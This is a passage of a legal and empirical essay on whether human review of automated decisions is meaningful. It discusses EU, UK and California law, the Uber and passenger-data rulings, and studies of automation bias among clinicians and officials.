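Genicot, writing on Verfassungsblog, welcomes the result but finds the test awkward for credit agencies. Whether a score counts as a decision or only as information depends on whether the bank using it treats it as the only criterion or as one factor among several. Yet the agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers, who may also include landlords, employers and insurers, will use the score. Genicot suggests treating credit scores as decisions in every case. He points to the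 US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how they are later used.

It is unclear how far the judgment helps the benefits claimant, because the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved: the person, the agency and the lender. If the benefits office buys its risk scores from an outside agency, the parallel is close. If it calculates them itself, one organisation is responsible for both the score and the decision, and a court can ask directly whether the official's review was real.

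### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this question on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without hearing their side, so they could no longer earn money through the app.

The drivers wanted to know what data and reasoning led to the deactivations. People have a stronger right to this information when a decision is solely automated, so the court had to decide whether Uber's staff had played a meaningful part in those decisions.

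On paper, humans had reviewed Uber's decisions to deactivate accounts. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case at first instance, describes a risk team that used software to detect possible fraud. Uber deactivated an account only after two employees on the team had agreed. This arrangement looks stricter than the one at the benefits office, where a single official clicks. The first court accepted that the decisions were not solely automated.

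The Court of Appeal reversed that finding. The barrister Jacob Turner (2023) reports that it concluded the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the court's reasons. Uber claimed that staff in Kraków had manually investigated every case after a fraud signal, but it did not show what these investigations involved. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

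The court ruled against Uber because the company had failed to show that its employees' review made a difference. The court did not need to find that the employees were unable to reject a fraud signal. An organisation with conscientious reviewers could lose in the same way if it kept no record of their work.

According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but the evidence did not establish this for the fourth. The firm concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

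The linked cases concerned more than deactivation. According to WageIndicator, the drivers' request to Ola also covered the company's "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and how it allocated journeys. Across the three cases, the court treated several such processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating fraud scores.

These rulings gave the drivers information but did not reinstate them. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), notes that the court granted most of their requests and expects major consequences for the disputed "right to an explanation" under the GDPR. The court also held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. Uber did not comply fully, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according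 to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a database entry by the EU agency Eurofound.

### The Uber fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over its deactivations. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber breached Article 22 and failed to inform drivers properly. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. According to the Board, Uber has since stopped these practices. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

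The authority imposed the fine over deactivations that involved no human review, not over token review. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They included temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The Amsterdam court had considered permanent deactivations for fraud, in which Uber said its risk team had taken part. In the fraud cases, the two decisions therefore concern different stages of Uber's process.

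Uber disputes part of the finding. In a Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and its policies provide for human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The appeal may therefore depend partly on whether any human took part, which comes before the question of whether the review was meaningful.

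Lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless advise companies that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough. That advice agrees with the 2017 guidelines and the Amsterdam ruling, but the fine adds little support for it. An employer that has someone click "confirm" on every deactivation would still have to consult those earlier authorities to learn whether that counts as human review.

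### Newer laws in the United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so having a human involved is not enough by itself. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The government can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

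The Act relaxes the rules on solely automated decisions. Organisations may generally make them if they inform people and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British company therefore has less to gain from a nominal reviewer than an EU company does, because it may usually automate the decision openly. This disadvantages the person affected, who may have to ask for human intervention after the decision has been made.

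California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 to employers who use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SmarterArticles, drawing on law firms' analyses of the bill, reports that employers may not rely solely on such a system. If they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output with information such as personnel records, a manager's evaluations or interviews with witnesses. An employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or considers inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

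| | EU (Article 22 GDPR) | UK (2025 Act) | California (SB 947) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Discipline and dismissal of workers |
| Trigger | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | No "meaningful human involvement" | Employer relies "primarily" on the system |
| Reviewer's task | Not defined in the article; guidelines require authority, competence and use of all relevant data | Not defined, but the extent of profiling is relevant | Corroborate the output with supporting information |
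| Main consequence | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards | No use of output that the reviewer cannot corroborate |

Under SB 947, an employer who relies mainly on the system remains covered even after adding a human reviewer. The reviewer has to do a specified task, which is a more concrete standard than "meaningful" review because a labour inspector can ask which records the reviewer consulted.

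SmarterArticles doubts that this will be enough and compares the law with Amazon's practice at a warehouse in Baltimore. Software there tracked how long each worker's scanner was idle and generated warnings and dismissals. The site had about 2,500 full-time staff, and Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon said supervisors could override the process. A reviewer under SB 947 would have to go further and find support for the software's output. But if the supporting records come from the same scanners, the reviewer may only confirm that the system copied its own figures correctly.

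Enforcement is also limited. Penalties reach $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the Act. They receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, but only after the employer has acted on the output.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the EU's GDPR as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that postponed the AI Act's oversight duties, needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. It would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies that deal with customers under contract would then have less reason to add a nominal reviewer. But the proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide which human reviews count.

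### Decisions that are neither automated nor human

Palmiotto objects that the legal categories miss most real systems. Using Derya Ozkul's empirical research on migration and asylum procedures in Europe, she finds that automated systems usually take over parts of a decision without replacing the human entirely. They sort applications, check identities or supply a risk assessment, and an official then decides.

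The UK Home Office used such a system for visa applications from 2015 to 2020. The tool assigned applicants to one of three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined those at higher levels more closely. When two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it used the tool only to allocate applications, not to decide them. It withdrew the tool before a court could hear the case. Even if officials had full authority over every visa, they might have been more likely to find a reason to refuse applicants whom the tool had marked for closer scrutiny.

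Article 22 can also protect the wrong people. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising visa-free travel, software checks each applicant against databases and risk indicators. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, an official decides. The only solely automated decisions are therefore favourable. Palmiotto agrees with the legal scholars Michael Veale and Reuben Binns that Article 22 covers these too, since the parallel EU rule for law enforcement is limited to "adverse" effects and Article 22 is not. An applicant whom the system wrongly flags gets a human decision, but she loses Article 22's specific guarantees if the official's involvement counts as meaningful, though the GDPR's general rules still apply.

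Palmiotto proposes a taxonomy that classifies systems by how they divide up decision-making. Lawyers could use it to work out which fundamental rights a system affects at each stage and which specialised laws apply, such as those on asylum. She intends it to complement the GDPR and the AI Act, and invites experts in other areas of public law to add to it. For the Home Office's tool, the analysis would start with the sorting by nationality and the right not to suffer discrimination, regardless of who signed the final refusal.

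Levitina would instead regulate the human and the machine together as a single decision-making process. Organisations would always have to tell people that they use automation, how much a human contributes and how the two interact. The benefits claimant would then learn about her risk score even if the official had real power to reject it.

Broader duties of this kind place a burden on businesses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even innocuous tools. The version he signed no longer requires employers to tell workers in advance which systems they use. A legislator who drops the word "solely" therefore needs another way to distinguish a fraud score from a spreadsheet that sorts files by date.

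In constitutional review, a court applying the proportionality test can examine any limit on a right, however much of the process is automated. The CJEU did so in its 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, where software selected travellers for human review.

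## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

Rules on human review assume that an official with enough authority and information will notice when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, where surgery or a panel of specialists can establish the right answer. The participants were generally free to reject the AI's output, so they were better placed than the benefits official.

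### The knee MRI study

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to read 200 knee MRI scans and decide whether a ligament had ruptured. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, with a two-week break between rounds. The researchers chose at random which round came first. This randomised crossover design allowed them to compare each clinician's readings with and without the AI.

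Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, so errors fell from about 1,000 to 290 in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those 290 errors, the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. Wang and colleagues attribute these 132 errors (the often-cited 45.5%) to automation bias.

The figure is a share of the errors that remained, and the 132 cases make up less than 2% of all readings. To find out how often clinicians caught the AI's errors, one has to look at the readings in which the AI was wrong. These were 9.1% of the total:

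| Clinician's diagnosis without AI | Same clinician's diagnosis with the wrong AI output | Share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

Clinicians therefore reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong. Without the AI, they were right about 77% of the time on the same scans, so the wrong output lowered their accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians went from wrong to right despite a wrong output, which suggests that people judge difficult scans differently on different days. Some of the 132 changes from right to wrong probably have the same cause, in which case 45.5% overstates the effect of automation bias.

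The AI alone would have been right in 90.9% of readings. Clinicians using it were right more often than that, and more often than when they worked without it. Bauer cites the study as a case where the AI Act's clause on awareness of automation bias fails, but on these figures the clinicians' review removed more than half of the system's errors.

Bauer's point about awareness is stronger. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely completely on the system, especially when it reported low confidence. The AI still misled them, more often when its confidence was low. In later interviews, the clinicians knew that the AI made mistakes but denied that it had misled them.

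On average, the AI misled each sports medicine specialist 1.6 times and each orthopaedic doctor without that training 4.5 times. The non-specialists also improved the most, with their accuracy rising from 79.0% to 95.5%. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would miss how often the AI misled them.

### Experience and AI training

Other experiments have produced much worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions on the screen were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. (The match with the figure from the knee study is a coincidence.)

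Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a trial of 44 physicians, all trained in AI. Half received error-free recommendations from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and averaged 84.9% in diagnostic accuracy. The other half received some flawed recommendations and averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

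Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap is the loss of useful help. A physician with no advice might also have scored below 84.9%. The knee study separates this loss from the harm done by wrong advice because its clinicians also read the same scans unaided. That may be one reason its results look milder. Another may be that the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, while the knee clinicians had seen examples of the system's mistakes.

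### Officials and selective adherence

The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, because participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

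This is consistent with the knee study, which counted every clinician the AI misled, even if a human colleague would have misled her just as much. A claimant who loses her benefits because an official trusted a wrong score is no better off if the official would also have trusted a colleague's wrong memo. For a court, the number of errors that get through matters more than whether people trust machines more than they trust other people.

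In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits one's stereotypes.

Selective adherence can make human review discriminatory even when the system is not. Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly flags 50 claimants from the majority and 50 from a minority. Officials reject the flags for 30 of the majority claimants but only 15 of the minority claimants. Twenty majority claimants and 35 minority claimants then lose their payments, and the whole difference comes from the human review.

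The evidence that officials behave this way is weaker. The participants in the first two experiments were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence. They suspect the timing affected the result. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. If so, publicity can make reviewers more careful, but it is not known how long the effect lasts.

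More recent work also suggests that results from the general public may not apply to professionals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to over-rely on the algorithm or to distrust it without justification.

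Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' training helped, but say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The public had taken the survey before the cadets, when AI tools were less familiar. Even so, the study is evidence that reviewers are not all equally gullible.

### Rejecting correct outputs

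A reviewer can also fail by overruling a system that is right. Psychologists call a general tendency to do this "algorithm aversion." In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, the latest revision of a paper first issued in 2023) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own information as independent evidence, although the two can overlap. If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement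 adds less than a second opinion based on a blood test would.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and seldom to a human assisted by AI. That would be awkward for laws that rely on human review of AI outputs, although the conclusion concerns only accuracy, not other reasons for wanting a human to decide.

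The best-known earlier evidence on how well people and AI perform together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a magazine article on the psychology of oversight, cites it among the research showing that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. When the AI is better than the human experts, together they may decide slightly better than the experts alone but rarely better than the AI alone.

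In-Mind gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, used by doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the doctor and the system make errors independently. In 100 cases they would disagree 26 times, with the system right in 18 and the doctor in 8. If the doctor always insisted on her own view, their joint accuracy would fall to 80%. If she overrode the system in a random half of the disagreements, it would be 85%. To improve on the system, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides, so she needs a way of recognising the 8 cases in which she is right and the system is wrong.

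She can do this if she knows something the system does not, such as what the patient told her that morning. The knee clinicians did improve on their AI, perhaps because they were nearly as accurate as it was and could see how confident it was in each diagnosis. In-Mind warns that people find it harder to tell right outputs from wrong ones as AI systems become more advanced. It also cites Gaube and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance in medical imaging.

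In the benefits example, an innocent claimant loses her income if the official accepts a false positive, while the public loses money to fraud if the official rejects a correct flag. An office that measures only overall accuracy cannot tell whether its reviewers protect claimants from false positives.

### Workload, timing, explanations and incentives

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. AI systems can also change how long people take. In the knee study, non-specialists spent 16.1 seconds on a scan without the AI and 8.9 seconds with it. Much of this may have been a gain in efficiency, but an office that sets its workload by the faster pace removes the time reviewers need for difficult cases.

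AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which having radiologists reach their own view before seeing the AI's output did little to reduce over-reliance. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings to a neighbouring category on a scale like the one used for breast images. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating first followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Those who made their own assessment first switched from a correct rating to the altered one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Writing down an answer first may still be useful because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought.

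Withholding the output may work better in some cases. Wang and colleagues identified 16 scans on which their AI was especially likely to mislead. In a simulation using existing data, they estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis of these scans would have prevented 41.7% of the misleading events while losing only 3.2% of the helpful corrections. They did not test this on new readings. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explored a similar approach for predictions that may be less accurate for certain groups of patients.

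Explanations have mixed effects. AuntMinnieEurope reports that adding explanations reduced both kinds of error in the study with altered ratings. But JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that image-based explanations did not offset the harm from systematically biased AI models. Clinicians from 13 US states in that study judged the causes of respiratory failure in short case descriptions that included X-rays, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

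Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, offers a possible reason for the difference. Citing a Stanford analysis, he writes that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have an incentive to check. For the benefits official, the note "undeclared account ending 4471" with a link to the bank record might meet the first condition, but a chart of 60 weighted factors probably would not.

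People also learn how far to trust a system from its record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Spatola reports that people in his own research came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and that this made them worse at noticing even obvious errors later.

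Feedback could counteract this, but an office may not receive much. An official who wrongly confirms a fraud score hears about the mistake only if the claimant appeals. Many claimants do not, so she may assume that her unchallenged confirmations were correct. The experiments above offer little evidence on whether regular feedback about wrong confirmations would solve the problem.

Incentives can reduce or increase automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that making people accountable to others reduces it, which may matter for judges and other officials whose decisions are public. Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval by superiors increase it, because they make it sensible for the person reviewing the output to accept it.

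### Do these results apply to real offices?

Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, objects that researchers draw general conclusions about oversight from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". He also thinks they treat human oversight as one thing when the law creates at least three roles: a final decision-maker, a system operator, and a worker who supplies one input to a longer process. A judge who reads a risk score and a contractor who labels images for an hourly wage have different powers, employers and reasons to speak up, so a result about one may be weak evidence about the other.

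The medical studies have limits of this kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in clinical practice reads 200 scans to diagnose a single condition, and that their clinicians had no patient to examine or be responsible for. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a similar point about the mammogram study, whose readers saw invented suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and a hospital might not keep using a system with that error rate for long.

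These differences could make experiments either overstate or understate over-reliance. People may be more careful in practice, when a real patient or claimant depends on them. But participants in an experiment are rested, know that someone is studying them and have no supervisor demanding 300 files a day. If errors are rarer in practice, reviewers may also be less alert to them. Goldenfein writes that empirical studies consistently indicate that oversight does not improve system performance, so his objection is to how far one can generalise from them.

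Field evidence is scarcer and somewhat more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied how hotline staff used Allegheny County's child welfare tool when a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The hotline staff had the caller's allegations and could consult records, so they may have noticed when a low score did not fit a family with a long history of reports. The fault also produced errors that contradicted the facts of the case. Staff would have more trouble noticing a flaw that skewed scores consistently, such as a tendency to rate poor families as slightly riskier than they were. The study is good evidence that real officials can catch errors, but it covers only one office and one kind of fault.

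### What a court could infer

A court hearing the benefits claimant's case could use this research to assess a government argument that wrong scores do no harm because a trained official checks them. Trained and experienced people still accept some of a system's wrong outputs, even when warned that it makes mistakes. Over-reliance is therefore a foreseeable risk, and the official's presence and training alone do not show how many errors she catches.

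The court could not infer that this official deferred to the system. It also could not apply a rate from one setting to another, because a finding that clinicians catch two thirds of an AI's errors on knee scans is not evidence of the rate for fraud files. Evidence about the individual case has to come from the office's own records and tests.

Human review can still be useful, and its failures don't show that full automation would be better. The knee clinicians improved on their AI, and the Allegheny County staff resisted some of their tool's errors. Both groups could act on what they noticed, but the benefits official cannot, so the government could not rely on those groups' success to defend her review.

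The court would also have to decide what to compare the review with. The government may compare officials using the software with officials working alone, which shows whether the software helps. If the government relies on the review as a safeguard, the relevant comparison is with the software alone, because that shows what the official adds. In the knee study, clinicians with AI were 9.2 percentage points more accurate than clinicians without it, but only 5.5 points more accurate than the AI alone. For the claimant, even the comparison with the software alone is incomplete unless it counts false positives separately, because an office could become more accurate overall by catching more fraud while still stopping payments to just as many innocent people.

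## How have courts treated human review when testing proportionality?

Between 2020 and 2023, courts in Luxembourg, The Hague, Karlsruhe and London examined four automated systems that limited people's rights. In all four, the software's output went to people before anyone acted against an individual. Only the Luxembourg court, the CJEU, made its finding on proportionality depend on what those people did.

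### How the EU screens air passengers

The CJEU's case concerns passenger name records, the data an airline holds about a booking, including the traveller's name, itinerary, and contact, payment and baggage details. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send these records to a passenger information unit in the member state concerned for flights between the EU and other countries. Member states use the records to look for people involved in terrorism or serious crime, and may extend the system to flights within the EU.

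The screening software first compares each record with databases or with criteria the unit has set in advance, such as booking and travel patterns that investigators associate with a particular crime. If the software reports a hit, an officer in the unit reviews it "by non-automated means". The unit may pass a hit to the police or another authority only after this review, and that authority then decides whether to act.

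The Belgian association Ligue des droits humains challenged its country's law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive itself was valid. The CJEU answered in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), usually called *Ligue des droits humains*.

### The interference and the error rate

The Court first established how far the directive limits the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter. It held in paragraph 96 that giving personal data to a public authority interferes with these rights, however the authority uses the data and even if nobody suffers any inconvenience. A passenger whom the reviewer clears has therefore still experienced an interference, although human review can reduce the harm that follows.

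The interference was also serious. The directive covered everyone on the flights concerned, even if nothing suggested they were dangerous. Taken together, the records could reveal people's travel habits, relationships and finances, and sometimes their health. The directive required units to keep the records for five years. In paragraph 111, the Court described the result as continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance.

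The Court expected the software to make some errors because it compared unverified passenger data with general criteria. In paragraph 106, the Court cited a European Commission document on 2018 and 2019, according to which individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false positives.

The Commission's figure comes from the reviewers' own verdicts, with no independent check like the known diagnoses in the knee MRI study. It shows that reviewers often rejected the software's results, which the benefits official cannot do, but not how many of the 100 remaining passengers were innocent or whether any of the 500 they cleared were real suspects.

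It is also unclear how difficult the reviewers' task was, because the figure combines two kinds of hit. When a passenger shares a name with a wanted man, an officer can compare their dates of birth and clear the passenger in seconds. A passenger who matches a pattern of suspicious travel is harder to clear, because he may fit the pattern perfectly even though he has done nothing wrong.

### Why suitability depended on human review

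The Court had no difficulty with the aim. Combating terrorism and serious crime can justify even a serious interference, although combating ordinary crime cannot.

Suitability was less obvious for a system with this error rate, though even one correct hit in six can be useful to investigators. In paragraph 123, the Court accepted that false positives and false negatives could limit the system's suitability. It found that they did not make the system unsuitable, because the software had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk.

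In paragraph 124, the Court added that, given the number of false positives, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human verification that follows. The Court did not explain this at length, but if the unit forwarded every hit, the police would receive at least six names for each person worth investigating. The reviewers reduce this list to one the police can use.

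This gives human review an unusual role in the proportionality test. In the library example, calling the supervisor mattered under necessity and balancing because it reduced the harm to visitors. In the passenger case, the reviewer also helps the measure achieve its aim.

The words "proper functioning" suggest that it is not enough for the law to provide for a review. But the Court looked at the directive's provisions on verification and found that they contributed to the aim, without examining how well the reviewers worked. It could therefore leave open whether the screening would become unsuitable if officers simply confirmed every hit, though that would be a plausible extension of paragraph 124.

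The Court of Justice of the European Union had already required a human check in a 2020 ruling on the automated analysis of phone and internet data. Any positive result had to be individually re-examined before the authorities took a measure against the person concerned. In a speech on automated decision-making, Biltgen (2024) refers to a much earlier case that involved no advanced software, *Commission v Spain* (2006). Spain had refused entry to foreign husbands of Spanish citizens because their names were on a shared list of unwanted persons. It lost because its officials had treated a match in the database as a decision, without checking whether the men were a threat.

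### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

To test necessity, the Court asked whether the directive limited the interference to what was "strictly necessary". EU judges should read a law in a way that keeps it valid where its wording allows, so the Court narrowed the directive instead of striking it down. Units may compare records only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert. They may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with some link to air travel. Member states may not apply it to all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. According to eucrim's *CJEU*, a note on the ruling, passengers' data must generally be deleted after six months unless the authorities have found a connection to terrorism or serious crime.

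The directive allows units to use "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the Court also concluded that this word excludes self-learning AI that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review.

In paragraph 195, the Court connected this exclusion to human review. It warned that self-learning technology could make the individual review "redundant", because it might be impossible to understand why an opaque program had flagged a particular passenger, and the officer would then have no reasons to examine. The passenger would have the same difficulty in court, especially if she wanted to show that the program discriminated. The Court thought this could deprive her of the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter.

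The judgment leaves the scope of the exclusion uncertain. A unit might train a model on old records and fix its 400 weights before using it. Because the model would no longer change by itself, the unit could argue that the model's criteria are "pre-determined" and that paragraph 194 does not apply. But an officer may find 400 weights just as hard to interpret when they are fixed, so the reasons in paragraph 195 would still count against the model.

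Paragraph 194 interprets one word in one directive, so the judgment does not ban self-learning systems in general. The law on the benefits office's software may not contain that word. Paragraph 195 matters more widely because it relies partly on the Charter. The claimant could cite it by analogy if neither she nor the official could find out why the software gave her a high score.

### The rules for individual review

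In paragraphs 202 to 213, the Court described how human review has to work. Some of these rules are in the directive, while others are the Court's interpretation of it:

| Who | Duty | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger information unit | Review every hit individually, and withhold it if it gives no ground for reasonable suspicion or if the processing appears to discriminate | 203–204 |
| Member state | Lay down clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers and keep their practice uniform | 205 |
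| Member state and unit | Make sure that reviewers have objective criteria for assessing hits and for detecting discrimination | 206 |
| Unit | Document all processing for the advance assessment, including the human reviews | 207 |
| Authorities that receive the results | Take no adverse decision on the automated result alone, prefer the human finding where applicable, and ensure that both steps were lawful | 208–209 |
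| The same authorities | Ensure that the person can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court | 210 |
| Court hearing her case | Have the opportunity to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs | 211 |
| Data protection officer and national supervisory authority | Monitor whether the automated processing is lawful | 212 |

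The reviewer in this scheme has much more power than the benefits official. She has to withhold a hit unless the evidence supports a reasonable suspicion. Under paragraph 208, an authority must also prefer the reviewer's finding to the software's where applicable. A police force would violate this rule if it arrested a passenger because of a hit that the reviewer had rejected.

In paragraph 180, the Court also required units to have the material and human resources for their reviews. It set no minimum review time per hit, but a government that gave one officer 300 difficult hits a day would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

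The passenger's access is more limited. During the administrative procedure, the authorities do not have to reveal the criteria, since a smuggler who knew them could avoid them. They must tell her enough about how the criteria and programs work for her to decide whether to sue. If she does, she and the court hearing her case must be able to examine the grounds and evidence, although the authorities may withhold material from her where state security is at risk. The Court applied the same duty of explanation to the criteria that human reviewers use, so a passenger can question the officer's reasoning as well as the software's output.

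The rules contain no measure of how well reviewers perform. An officer could follow the guidance, fill in the documentation and still miss many false positives. The Court asked units to identify false positives "as much as possible", without setting a target or requiring anyone to test the reviewers on cases with known answers. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, the rules deal with causal power and much of epistemic access, but contain little on self-control or intentions, such as whether an officer stays alert through a long shift or has a reason to prefer confirming hits.

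The first reviewers do not have to be independent either. They work for the unit that runs the software and sets its criteria, and they have to check whether those criteria discriminate. The Court was stricter about a later stage, when the police ask a unit to disclose and reassess a passenger's record after the flight. Under paragraphs 223 to 226, a court or an independent authority must normally approve such a request first. This authority must be free from external influence and a third party in relation to whoever requests the data.

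Given all these limits, the Court concluded that the directive stayed within what was strictly necessary and found nothing that affected its validity. Human review contributed a great deal to this result, but the limits on databases, crimes and flights were also needed, so a government could not defend similar screening by pointing to human review alone.

### Does the judgment trust reviewers too much?

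Critics accept that the Court restricted the directive but question whether that was enough. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary on the ruling, notes that the Court changed almost all of the directive's central provisions but still upheld an instrument of indiscriminate surveillance. It asks why the Court chose this route.

The Court left the directive in force and each member state had to put the Court's reading into practice, so many of the safeguards for human review now depend on national governments. A passenger in a country that was slow to draw up review criteria could be screened without this protection. If the Court had annulled the directive, EU legislators would have had to write the review rules into a new law before screening could continue.

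The digital rights network EDRi also regretted the outcome, objecting in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the Court accepted error-prone screening on condition that a person checks the results. That check helps a wrongly flagged passenger only if the reviewer notices the error. The Court required reviewers to look for errors, but its rules on individual review did not mention automation bias.

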